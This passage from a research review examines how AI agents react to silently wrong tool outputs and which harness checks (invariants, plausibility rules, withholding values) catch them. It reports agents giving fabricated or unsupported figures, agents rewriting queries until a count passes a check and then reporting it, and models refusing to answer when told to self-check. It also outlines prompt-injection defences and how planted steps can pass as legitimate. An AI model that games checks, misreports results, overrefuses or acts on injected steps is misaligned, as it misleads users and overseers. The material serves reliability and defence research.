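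The paper then tested one of these external defences, Progent, more thoroughly. Progent reduced the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed by hand to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, although a more skilled attacker might have got past it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that automatically adapts its attacks to each defence, also found that some defences still gave protection, especially those built into the system around the model.

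*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating data from instructions can't fully prevent prompt injection, because whether an agent should act on a piece of text depends on the context. For example, a user may want an agent to follow the steps in an installation guide, which a strict separation would prevent. But if the agent is allowed to follow them, an attacker can write a harmful step that looks like a normal part of the guide. The paper concludes that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden action seems legitimate, unless the rules are so tight that they also block legitimate actions.

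The argument is convincing for any defence that has to judge whether a request is appropriate. It is less convincing for limits on what the agent can do. If an agent has no means of making payments, a false installation guide can't make it pay anyone, however plausible the request looks.

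## How AI agents respond to wrong tool outputs

A simple thermostat acts on every reading it receives. An AI agent could do better, because a language model can compare a tool's result with the rest of the task and with what it learned in training. But in an early experiment by Sun and colleagues in 2024, models copied a broken calculator's answers. More recent experiments test agents on longer tasks, where they have more chances to catch a wrong result and to be misled by it.

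### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

Kraishan compared announced and silent faults on the same 24 simulated tasks, which included booking travel, trading and managing files. The six models were a reasoning version and a standard version each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each faulty trial had one fault, after which the tools worked normally, except that a missing tool stayed missing. Trials without a fault served as the control. The planned fault never occurred in some of the 1,920 trials, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool. Excluding these left 1,694 for analysis.

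| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Task ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silently altered value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

To measure these reactions, another model read one tool call, its result and the agent's next message, without knowing whether there had been a fault. The 26.8% in the top row means that some of the reactions to altered values would have happened anyway. Suppose an agent questions 26.8% of results whatever they contain, and also notices a share n of the silent faults:

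n + (1 − n) × 0.268 = 0.588

This gives n ≈ 0.44, compared with 0.88 for announced faults. The correction is rough, because agents probably don't question results at random. The baseline also matters when using an agent's doubts as an alarm. If one result in 100 were silently wrong, only about 2% of the results the agent questioned would be wrong.

Recovery also needs a baseline, because an agent can do the same task differently each time. Two fault-free runs by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The test may understate the effect of altered values, though, because it compared the final state of the simulated environment, not what the agent told the user. If an agent read a false account balance and repeated it to the user, the account would be unchanged and the trial could still count as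 a recovery.

The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their standard versions and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered at about the same rate. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because there were only three pairs of models and the difference was clearest in the Qwen pair. Kraishan also told one pair to check whether each result was what they expected. The pair noticed 59.6% of the silent faults with this instruction and 60.6% without it.

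### Silent errors in shopping tasks

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on e-commerce tasks. In its example of a silent error, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update, the profile tool lists the user's interest as "blockchain" instead of "local sports".

Each model took over a partly finished task from a fixed record of earlier tool calls. The record came in three versions: one contained a correct value, one a plausible but wrong value, and one an obvious failure. The model could then continue in any way, and calling the original tool again would return the correct data. There were 167 of these three-version sets, drawn from nine real workflows.

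| Version | Tasks completed correctly, range across models | Agent noticed and responded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 72–83% | n/a |
| Obvious failure | 51–56% | 47–59% |
| Silent error | 28–40% | 21–34% |

Every model did worse with a silent error than with an obvious failure. Claude Opus 4.8 handled silent errors best, but its success rate still fell from 76.5% with correct values to 40.3% with silent errors. The noticing rates are not directly comparable with Kraishan's because, to count as noticing, an agent had to identify the anomaly and act on it.

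Agents often failed even after noticing the error. Among runs in which the agent noticed, 65.5% succeeded if it called the original tool again and 38.7% if it didn't. One agent reconstructed the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, but still failed because it then redefined the time window and picked the wrong comment. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also had three of the models judge each result's reliability before using it. The models noticed more errors and called the original tool more often, but their success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise.

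The models kept only 18% of their normal success rate when the false value was a category that was too broad or too narrow, but 61% when it was a similar but incorrect item. A wrong category may be harder to catch because nothing about the word "blockchain" is suspicious until the agent compares it with what the user watches. In a car, an engineer would have to program this kind of check against related signals in advance. A language model can make the comparison without such a program, but in these tests the models usually didn't.

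### Incomplete data and wrong answers

An agent's response also depends on what a failed tool call returns. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford tested this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), using two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on tasks that involved real files and databases. In one experiment, they made the same tool call fail at the same point and varied only what it returned.

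| What the agent received | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | No answer, or an honest report of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| An empty but valid result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents gave more than twice as many wrong answers when they received part of the data as when they received none and were told so. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, but this agent correctly added up the rows it had. Its error came from bad input, like that of a thermostat with a faulty thermometer.

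In 91% of runs across the wider study, agents repeated a call at most once after it returned partial or malformed data. Repeating the call would have returned damaged data again, but each task could be solved another way.

When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, the share of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% across all types of fault. They compared the same models with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared models with different training or settings, so the two results don't conflict. Some reasoning can help an agent catch bad data even if a model built to reason at length is no better at it.

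### Why agents recovered in another experiment

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found much better recovery. The experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The researchers took runs in which the agent had answered correctly, replaced one important tool output with a faulty one, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. They compared the results with the original runs.

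Across 3,175 altered runs with three models and six kinds of fault, agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the graded runs. In 54.8% of graded runs, or about 63% of the successful ones, the agent reached the correct answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually did not notice when it was fluently written but wrong. Recovery rates ranged from 71–78% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94–98% for GPT-4.1.

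The difference from the shopping tasks probably comes more from the design of the tests than from the models. Every HotpotQA run began as a success, while the shopping agents failed 17–28% of tasks even with correct values. These different starting success rates explain only a small part of the gap, because the shopping agents kept 35–53% of their normal success rate after a silent error.

Memory and later evidence probably explain more. During training, a model may have learned the answer to a question about a famous person, but it can't have learned which videos a particular shopper watches. An agent answering a HotpotQA question has to keep searching for other facts, so it may find the correct evidence without deciding to check anything. In the shopping tasks, the agent generally had to doubt the value and go back to the tool that supplied it.

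In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both explanations. They kept the agent and its instructions the same and changed only what the tools returned. The table shows F1 scores for Qwen2.5-7B on 300 HotpotQA questions. F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, and 100 is a perfect match.

| What the search tool returned | F1 score |
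|---|---|
| Correct evidence | 44.8 |
| One wrong page, then correct evidence | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Plausible but wrong pages throughout | 9.5 |
| Off-target paragraphs throughout | 4.7 |

A single early error did little damage when correct evidence followed. When the errors continued, the agent did worse than it did with no evidence. Memory also mattered, because GPT-4o could answer many of the questions unaided. It scored 52.7 without evidence and 65.8 with correct evidence.

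The calculator test by Zhang, Wan and colleagues is the closest parallel to a biased sensor. On 100 school-level maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B answered 83% correctly with a working calculator and 52% when the calculator returned nothing. With a calculator whose whole-number results were always about 10% off, it answered 14% correctly, so it would have done much better by ignoring the calculator.

GPT-4o also did badly when the search tool returned only off-target paragraphs, scoring 2.8. It used an average of 7.8 of the 8 steps allowed, which suggests that it kept searching for better ones rather than simply accepting them. A thermostat would have acted on the first reading, whereas GPT-4o's failure was more like that of a system with no fallback, because it didn't return to the answers it could have given from memory.

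Real tools can also keep making the same error, like the catalogue service that ignored a misnamed filter. When the tools in a test go back to returning correct outputs, a high recovery rate is weak evidence of how an agent would handle that service.

### Ignoring a correct result

An agent that distrusts its tools can make the opposite mistake and reject a correct result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate questions that required a tool. The tool returned a value that differed from the one the model probably remembered, such as an unexpected share price, and the test treated the tool's value as correct. Another 250 questions, which needed no tool, served as controls.

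Most models used the value once they had called the tool. Llama 3.1 8B called the tool but ignored its result on 30.4% of the questions, and the 70B version did so on 11.2%. For the other 17 models, the rate was between 0.7% and 5.5%. Every model except Llama 3.1 8B failed more often by not calling the tool than by ignoring its result.

Finance had the highest rate of ignored results, with a median of 12.2% across those 17 models, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. These two figures come from a stricter automatic test that can count a correct paraphrase as an ignored result. Soni suggests that models may use remembered share prices and company values instead of the tool's figures.

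The results also help explain the failures with silent errors. A model may be unable to tell a correct value that contradicts its memory from a false one. If it accepts nearly every surprising value, it will do well on ToolFailBench and badly when the tool is wrong, while a more suspicious model may do worse on ToolFailBench but better when the tool is wrong. Engineers face the same trade-off when they set the threshold for a plausibility check. An agent can avoid some of it by checking a second source, but ToolFailBench doesn't test this because the model must answer after one round of tool use.

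### How closely do agents resemble a fixed control law?

An agent is most like a flight computer acting on a faulty sensor reading when it receives a fluent, well-formed result and has no reason to consult anything else. In that situation, it will often use the value. But agents don't accept everything they read. *ToolGate* (2026) compared an image-interpreting agent's answers before and after tool calls. When the agent's first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, it switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). It did not necessarily reject the tool's output in the other 86%, because some of the wrong outputs may not have contradicted its first answer.

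The larger difference is that agents are less predictable. Given the same flight conditions, the original MCAS would respond to a false reading of 18° the same way every time, so engineers could find the flaw in advance and fix it. An agent's response depends on the wording of the tool result, the model's memory, the remaining steps of the task and chance. This flexibility can save a task that a fixed rule would have ruined, but designers can't rely on it as a safety check. Kraishan's agents reacted to fewer than 60% of silent faults, well below the 90% coverage target for level B in ISO 26262.

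Newer models will probably handle wrong tool outputs better than the models in these experiments, but this ability may improve more slowly than their others. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that as model size increased, fault tolerance improved 3.66 times more slowly than basic task performance.

Even if agents recover more often, a tool's maintainers won't learn that it is faulty when an agent reaches the right answer without mentioning the wrong output. The next agent to use the tool may not recover.

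## Applying sensor checks to tool outputs

Because agents often accept a false result that looks normal, some researchers have moved the checking from the model to the harness. Dip and colleagues, who measured how real research services ignore misnamed filters, built a harness called SilentGuard and compared it with simpler protections. They tested repeated queries, plausibility rules, comparisons between related results, and limits on what the agent may do with a suspect value.

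### The catalogue benchmark

The AgentOrchBench benchmark has 36 tasks, in each of which the agent must find how many of 400 catalogue records meet two or three conditions. The records are synthetic, so a model can't have learned the counts in training. The catalogue returns only a total, so the agent can't read the records and count them itself. In each faulty run, the server has one persistent fault but still reports success. Depending on the run, it drops the last condition, ignores one field, joins the conditions with OR instead of AND, ignores the word NOT, caps every total at 5, or adds 1 to every total.

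The main experiment used seven open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout; OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b; Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra; Google's Gemma 3 27B; and Microsoft's Phi-4. Without protection, they gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulty runs, a correct one in 16.4% and no count in 9.6%. Most of the correct answers probably came from runs with the fault that ignores NOT, which doesn't affect queries without that word. Under the other five faults, about 88% of answers were wrong. With no fault, the models answered 84.9% of tasks correctly.

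### Asking again

Sending every query twice and using the second answer left 74.4% of answers wrong, no better than the 74.0% without protection. Showing the agent both answers left 74.9% wrong. The fault was still present on the second query.

Repeating the call did help when the fault cleared. ToolMaze, the benchmark that Zhu, Ma and colleagues introduced in *When Tools Fail*, has multi-step workflows in which a tool may fail only on its first call. Dip and colleagues made a version in which the fault lasts for two calls. In all three rows of the table, the agent also received a checklist and warnings about suspicious results.

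| Tasks completed on ToolMaze | Fault on first call | Fault on first two calls | Fault on every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic repetition | 39.9% | 32.5% | 25.6% |
| Every call sent twice | 60.4% | 56.0% | 27.0% |
| SilentGuard | 47.6% | 46.4% | 24.4% |

SilentGuard repeats a call only if the result fails a check, which probably explains why it did worse than blind repetition on short faults. But blind repetition is dangerous when a call changes something. Blind repetition duplicated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or other actions per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking whether an action has already taken effect before trying it again. If a payment request times out, for example, the harness looks up the payment first, because it may have gone through.

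### Learned plausibility rules

Engineers usually write plausibility limits by hand. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that generates them automatically from successful tool calls. If a field appears in at least three examples and always contains a number above zero, the program adds a rule that it must be positive. Fields such as currency or order status get a list of allowed values. Other rules cover missing fields, data types, the order of dates, fixed relations between two numbers, and values that should match the request, such as a flight number. The program learned 15,041 rules from 400 fault-free workflows without using a language model.

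If a weather tool that has always returned the temperature as a whole number returns it as text, the monitor flags the result but leaves it visible. In an audit on ToolMaze, the monitor's rules caught 79.6% of silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of correct results.

The same method was almost useless on the catalogue. Dip and colleagues found that the rules raised an alarm in 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of fault-free runs, so an alarm was, if anything, weak evidence that the count was right. The rules can miss a wrong total because a reported 120 is a positive whole number in the expected field even when the true total is 30.

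Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested their rules on faults based on the real incidents that Wu had classified. Someone who had not seen the rules wrote these faults, and detection fell to about 46%. With one model, the rules caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about a structured value, but only 6 of 27 that corrupted text inside a plausible string.

Language models did no better at judging a count by its appearance. In the catalogue test, 72.3% of answers were wrong with a checklist in the prompt, 73.8% with a reviewer that examined each call before it ran, and 71.7% with a judge that rated each result. Such reviewers are more useful when the response itself reveals the fault. Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*, describe one for responses that report success but contain text such as "Service under maintenance". It nearly doubled one measure of success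 on database queries.

### Comparing one count with another

The harness can expose a false count by asking the catalogue two more questions. Suppose 120 records are human and 30 of those are liver samples. The remaining 90 human records must come from other tissues, so the liver and non-liver counts should add up to 120. If the service ignores the tissue filter, it returns 120 for both, and the sum is 240. In general, if N is the number of records the service returns for a query:

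N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Dip and colleagues call this the count identity. It is an invariant, meaning it must hold if the service works correctly, and it plays the same role as a parity relation between sensors. The next table assumes that 50 of the catalogue's 400 records are liver samples, including the 30 human ones.

| How the service behaves | Human and liver | Human and not liver | Sum | Human | Check |
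|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 30 | 90 | 120 | 120 | passes |
| Ignores the tissue filter | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | fails |
| Uses OR instead of AND | 140 | 380 | 520 | 120 | fails |
| Caps totals at 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | fails |
| Adds 1 to each total | 31 | 91 | 122 | 121 | fails |
| Ignores NOT | 30 | 30 | 60 | 120 | fails, although 30 is right |
| Counts "liver organoid" as liver | 35 | 85 | 120 | 120 | passes, although 35 is wrong |

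The difference between the two sides contains no measurement noise, unlike a residual from a physical sensor, so the harness can reject a count that is off by 1. But no threshold can catch the fault in the last row of the table, where the service puts five records in the wrong group, because the two groups still add up to the whole.

Missing data can also make a correct service fail the check. If 10 of the 120 human records have no tissue entry, a database may leave them out of both groups, and the sum is 30 + 80 = 110 instead of 120. A third query for records with a missing value solves this. *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* (2025) describes this query as part of Ternary Logic Partitioning, a method that Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su developed to test database software. They found 175 bugs with it, including 77 logic bugs, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's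 *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2021). SilentGuard uses only the two-way version. It also assumes that the data stay the same between queries, which may not be true of a live service.

For a query with several conditions, SilentGuard tests each condition in turn, which takes two extra queries per condition. Running every test flagged 97.2% of faulty results. Stopping at the first failed test flagged just as many and used an average of 2.3 extra queries per faulty result.

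On real services, a simpler check reduced wrong answers about as much as SilentGuard did. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name for each of nine public research services. Without protection, 89.8% of answers were wrong. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3%, while rejecting any filter name missing from the service's published list reduced it to 21.0% by itself. The rejection made an otherwise silent fault visible to the agent, which could then correct its query. The share of correct answers rose from 3.5% to about 70%.

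Checking names against a list of valid ones can't catch a wrong value. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a wildlife database, gave the wrong date format, the service ignored the date, and every answer was wrong despite the name check. SilentGuard also changes a filter's value to see whether the count changes. This cut wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% were correct, because agents mostly gave no count.

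### From a warning to a withheld value

Evidence of a fault made little difference when the agent could ignore it. In one comparison, a judge model that saw the results of the extra queries flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of fault-free ones. The table shows the share of wrong answers with and without this evidence.

| | Judge advises the agent | Harness blocks suspect counts |
|---|---|---|
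| Judge doesn't see the extra queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge sees the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

The agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the runs that the better-informed judge flagged. Dip and colleagues then replaced the judge with the count identity and varied what happened after a failed check.

| Response to a failed check | Correct with no fault | Wrong under faults | Lowest and highest model |
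|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 84.9% | 74.0% | 32% and 87% |
| Warning | 86.3% | 70.1% | 19% and 87% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 83.5% | 18.2% | 0% and 59% |
| Value withheld | 84.9% | 1.7% | 0% and 3.7% |

The agents did react to warnings. In an earlier version of the test, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so a careful user might have doubted some of them. But most agents seemed to assume they had to give a number until the prompt allowed them to say that they couldn't determine it. That permission was ineffective without evidence of a fault. When the prompt combined it with only a general caution, 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

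SilentGuard withholds a count in three steps:

1. It repeats a query that fails the check, in case the fault has cleared.
2. If the new result also fails, it removes the count before the agent sees it.
3. It rejects an answer containing an unverified count up to twice, then answers that the count cannot be determined.

Removing the failed count matters, because when the harness applied the same rule to answers but left that count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong, and the rate reached 24.8% for one model. Agents often kept changing the query until a different count passed the check, then reported that count.

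The redesigned 737 MAX both warns the pilots and restricts the computer. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists new flight control software to prevent false MCAS activation and an alert that tells pilots when the two angle-of-attack vanes disagree. According to Aviation Today (2020), the software disables the system that includes MCAS if the vanes differ by at least 5.5° for a set time. On the original aircraft, the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator, according to review text published by the US Senate Commerce Committee. Even with a working alert, MCAS could still have pushed the nose down while the pilots interpreted the message.

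Withholding a suspect count from an agent is like disabling MCAS, because the count can no longer cause an action. A warning to the agent is weaker than a cockpit alert in one respect, because the alert reaches pilots who can overrule the computer, while the harness sends its warning to the model that is about to use the number.

### The same test on frontier models

Dip and colleagues later ran the main methods on three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The table gives the share of wrong answers under silent faults.

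| Method | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Model runs the count check itself | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Value withheld | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Sol had the highest error rate without protection but responded best to a warning. Luna did slightly worse with a warning than without one. Asking the models to run the check themselves seemed effective on tasks with faults, but it lowered their average accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they became too cautious to answer. With SilentGuard, accuracy on fault-free tasks was 98.1%.

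All three models come from one company. Dip and colleagues ran this part on an internal platform at Genentech, a biotechnology company, and could not release the logs, so outsiders can't investigate why the models responded so differently.

### Warnings that name another tool

Panthi and Abdelfattah got better results with warnings the agent could ignore. They tested four DeepSeek and Qwen models on 80 difficult ToolMaze workflows with silent faults. The monitors raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, improved from 5 to 20 completed workflows out of 80.

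Their warnings also listed other tools that could do the same job. To find out which part of the message helped, they tested two models on 57 new workflows, attaching a general warning to every tool result, both with and without the list of other tools.

| Message attached to each result | Workflows completed, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Warning only | 30 |
| Warning and list of tools | 43 |

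In a separate test, identifying the suspicious value made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed an improvement smaller than about 18 percentage points. The list helped because ToolMaze often has a second tool for the same task, whereas the catalogue had no obvious substitute. When Dip and colleagues added recovery tools to their warning, wrong answers fell to 37.2%, but correct answers did not increase, and agents mostly stopped giving a count instead.

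The monitor's benefit also depends on whether the fault prevents the agent from finishing. In simulated retail tasks, one model completed 6 of 50 when the tool returned an invalid order status, and 20 of 50 when the monitor flagged the error. When the payment total didn't match the items, it completed 35 of 50 with or without the monitor. Warnings can also do harm. On fault-free ToolMaze tasks, false alarms caused five runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, though they also rescued five that would have failed.

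SilentGuard warns when a learned rule fails, but withholds the value only if the rule's estimated false-alarm rate is at most 1%. It estimates this rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of correct examples that satisfied the rule, so withholding a value requires at least 98 examples. In the ToolMaze runs, the best-supported rule that failed had 52 examples, which gives an estimate of 1.85%, so SilentGuard never withheld a value.

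### Abstentions, new faults and false repairs

SilentGuard's low error rate on the catalogue comes mostly from declining to give a count. Under faults, it answered that the count could not be determined 95.8% of the time, and its correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The fault that ignores NOT probably explains much of this drop, because it makes the check reject correct counts. Each faulty run also took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used almost three times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes.

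Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. During faults, withholding is better than no protection when:

λ > (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7) ≈ 0.19

So withholding counts is worthwhile if a wrong count does at least about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. A scientist choosing samples for an experiment would probably accept that trade. For a rough first look at a catalogue, an approximate number with a warning might be more useful.

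An alternative is automatic repair, in which the harness calculates the count a different way and releases the new result if it passes a check. Repair gave 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones on the faults it was designed for. Dip and colleagues then wrote six new types of fault and tested the harness, without a language model, on 216 cases.

| Method | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
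| No protection | 132 (61.1%) | 84 | 0 |
| Value withheld | 53 (24.5%) | 41 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 102 (47.2%) | 79 | 35 |

All 53 wrong answers in the middle row came from faults that kept the counts consistent. Automatic repair released the same 53 and added 49 more wrong counts, which it marked as verified. In 34 of the 49, the service had left out part of its data, and in the other 15 it had counted some records more than once. The second route had the same problem but produced numbers that agreed.

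A wrong count labeled as repaired is worse than an unexplained wrong count because the label gives the user a reason not to check it. Repair is reasonable when the designer knows the fault and can show that the alternative calculation avoids it. Otherwise the harness should present the recalculated number as an estimate or withhold it.

### Virtual sensors for groups of agents

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, borrow more directly from engineering. They adapt a manufacturing method called Stream of Variation, which traces how an error at one stage of production affects later stages. A part drilled slightly off-centre, for example, may cause a bad fit several machines later. Their stages are the steps of a system in which several language-model agents divide up a task, and their virtual sensors are numbers calculated from each agent's output. The model closely resembles the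 one behind an observer:

x(k) = F x(k−1) + B u(k) + H z(k) + noise

y(k) = C x(k) + noise

- x is the hidden condition of the task at stage k.
- u is the information given to that stage.
- z is an error introduced there.
- y is the virtual measurement.
- F describes how earlier errors carry forward, and B, H and C describe how the other quantities enter or appear.

The program learns normal behaviour from fault-free runs. After a failed run, it compares the measurements with the model's predictions and looks for the error that best explains the differences. In the paper's illustration, x has three parts, for retrieval, reasoning and verification. An error of size 1 would leave these traces:

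| Source of the error | Change at stage 1 | Change at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact retrieved at stage 1 | 1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.45, 0.32 |
| Reasoning mistake at stage 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

Only the first error affects the earlier stage. Both errors affect the second stage, but in different proportions. Beard's detection filter uses the same idea.

AgentSoV found the exact faulty step in 37.5% of failed runs on a tool-calling benchmark and 39.3% on Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. The best GPT-5.5 prompting method scored 16.5% and 31.5%. When Zhang and colleagues removed AgentSoV's term for carrying errors forward, its accuracy fell to 27.6% and 35.9%. They also used AgentSoV to decide where to place virtual sensors. On Magentic-One, monitoring 10% of the stages worked as well as monitoring all of them.

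These results are useful for finding the cause of a failure, but the method analyses a run after it has ended, so it doesn't block a false value. It would probably also miss the catalogue fault, in which a successful call returns 120 instead of 30, because its four measurements for tool-calling agents cover only unusual argument names, missing calls, failed calls and unresolved errors.

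## Where tool outputs differ from sensor readings

A vane on an aircraft's nose measures one quantity, and the laws of motion limit how that quantity can change in the next second, so a computer can predict the vane's reading from the aircraft's pitch and flight path. A web search, by contrast, can return any text. If an agent searches for a company's chief executive and gets the name of last year's, it can't use physics to predict the right name or rule out the wrong one.

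Many tools are more predictable than a sensor. If an agent writes a file and reads it back, the two versions should match exactly. If a bank account starts the month with $500, receives $200 and pays out $150, it must end with $550. A sensor check needs a threshold that allows for noise, but a one-cent difference in the account balance is an error.

*ProbeID* (2026) gives some idea of how common such regular behaviour is. It tested 18 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Ten of them, including servers for files, Git version control and SQLite databases, returned the same results in all three rounds. Results varied for four servers, one for weather and three that search documentation or research papers.

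A tool can return the same result every time and still be wrong, as with the catalogue's inflated counts. That error came to light because the counts violated an invariant. There is no similar invariant for checking the chief executive's name, so the agent needs another source.

### Tools that change without notice

Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails because many identical units work for years under similar conditions. The investigators of Qantas 72, for example, had data from millions of flight hours. The tools AI agents use often change too quickly for anyone to collect a record like that.

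In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked remote MCP servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, mainly because servers returned errors, which an agent can at least notice. In a separate collection of 515 published servers, the latest versions had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools. The team also tested 12 models on tasks with tools that a language model had altered in similar ways. GPT-5.4 scored 13.7% lower with the altered tools than with the originals, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.4% lower.

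The public registry of MCP servers doesn't give enough warning when servers change. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared versions of about 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. In 40.6%, the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Many of these changes may have been harmless rewording, but 370 servers moved to a different host under the same name. The registry keeps no record of what each server's tools do, so it doesn't show changes in their behaviour.

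A small change to a tool's software can reverse the effect of a correct request. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, describe two releases of a GitHub server that both let an agent create a code repository by giving only its name. Version 1.3.0 makes the repository public by default, and version 1.4.0 makes it private. If an agent reads the instructions for the newer version but its request goes to a machine still running the older one, the code becomes public. Explicitly requesting a private repository avoids the problem.

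Tools are easier to test than sensors. A harness could send a tool 300 questions with known answers every morning, and a perfect score would be good evidence that the tool fails less than 1% of the time. But that evidence applies only to questions like those in the test, and only until the tool's next release.

Always using the same release of a tool helps, but *ProbeID* notes that "a pinned version does not pin behavior", because a program can stay the same while the remote service it relies on changes. Still, only 4 of the 59 tools in that test behaved differently after 24 hours, and three of those belonged to the weather server, where new readings are normal.

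### News reports with one source

An aircraft designer can see that three vanes have the same part number, but an agent that finds the same claim on three websites usually can't tell whether they copied it from one place. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for near-copies and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches they examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because their sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many matching articles.

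The next experiment tested whether language models treat copies as separate confirmations. It used 80 invented false claims about people who don't exist, so the models had no relevant knowledge. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
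| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Copies strongly influenced the two smaller models, which ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro always followed the note when the copies were identical. When the three reports used different wording, it accepted all of the claims if there was no note and 36% of them if there was one.

Software can remove many copies before the model reads them. In a test on real articles with false claims inserted, showing Phi-4 only one report from each group of copies cut its acceptance of those claims from at least 57% to 9%. Comparing the wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues caught most of the rewritten articles with a second test, which checked whether a report mentioned any new names. That test also missed most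 real articles that drew on the same source in less obvious ways.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Asking a second model to check the first has a similar weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
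|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

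Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option can be much more plausible than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error. But if an agent uses a second model to check its answers, a plausible wrong answer is just as harmful as a flaw the models share.

Later studies found the same problem to different degrees. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports a milder effect. Models of different lineage agreed on 43.9% of their shared errors, 11.6 percentage points above chance.

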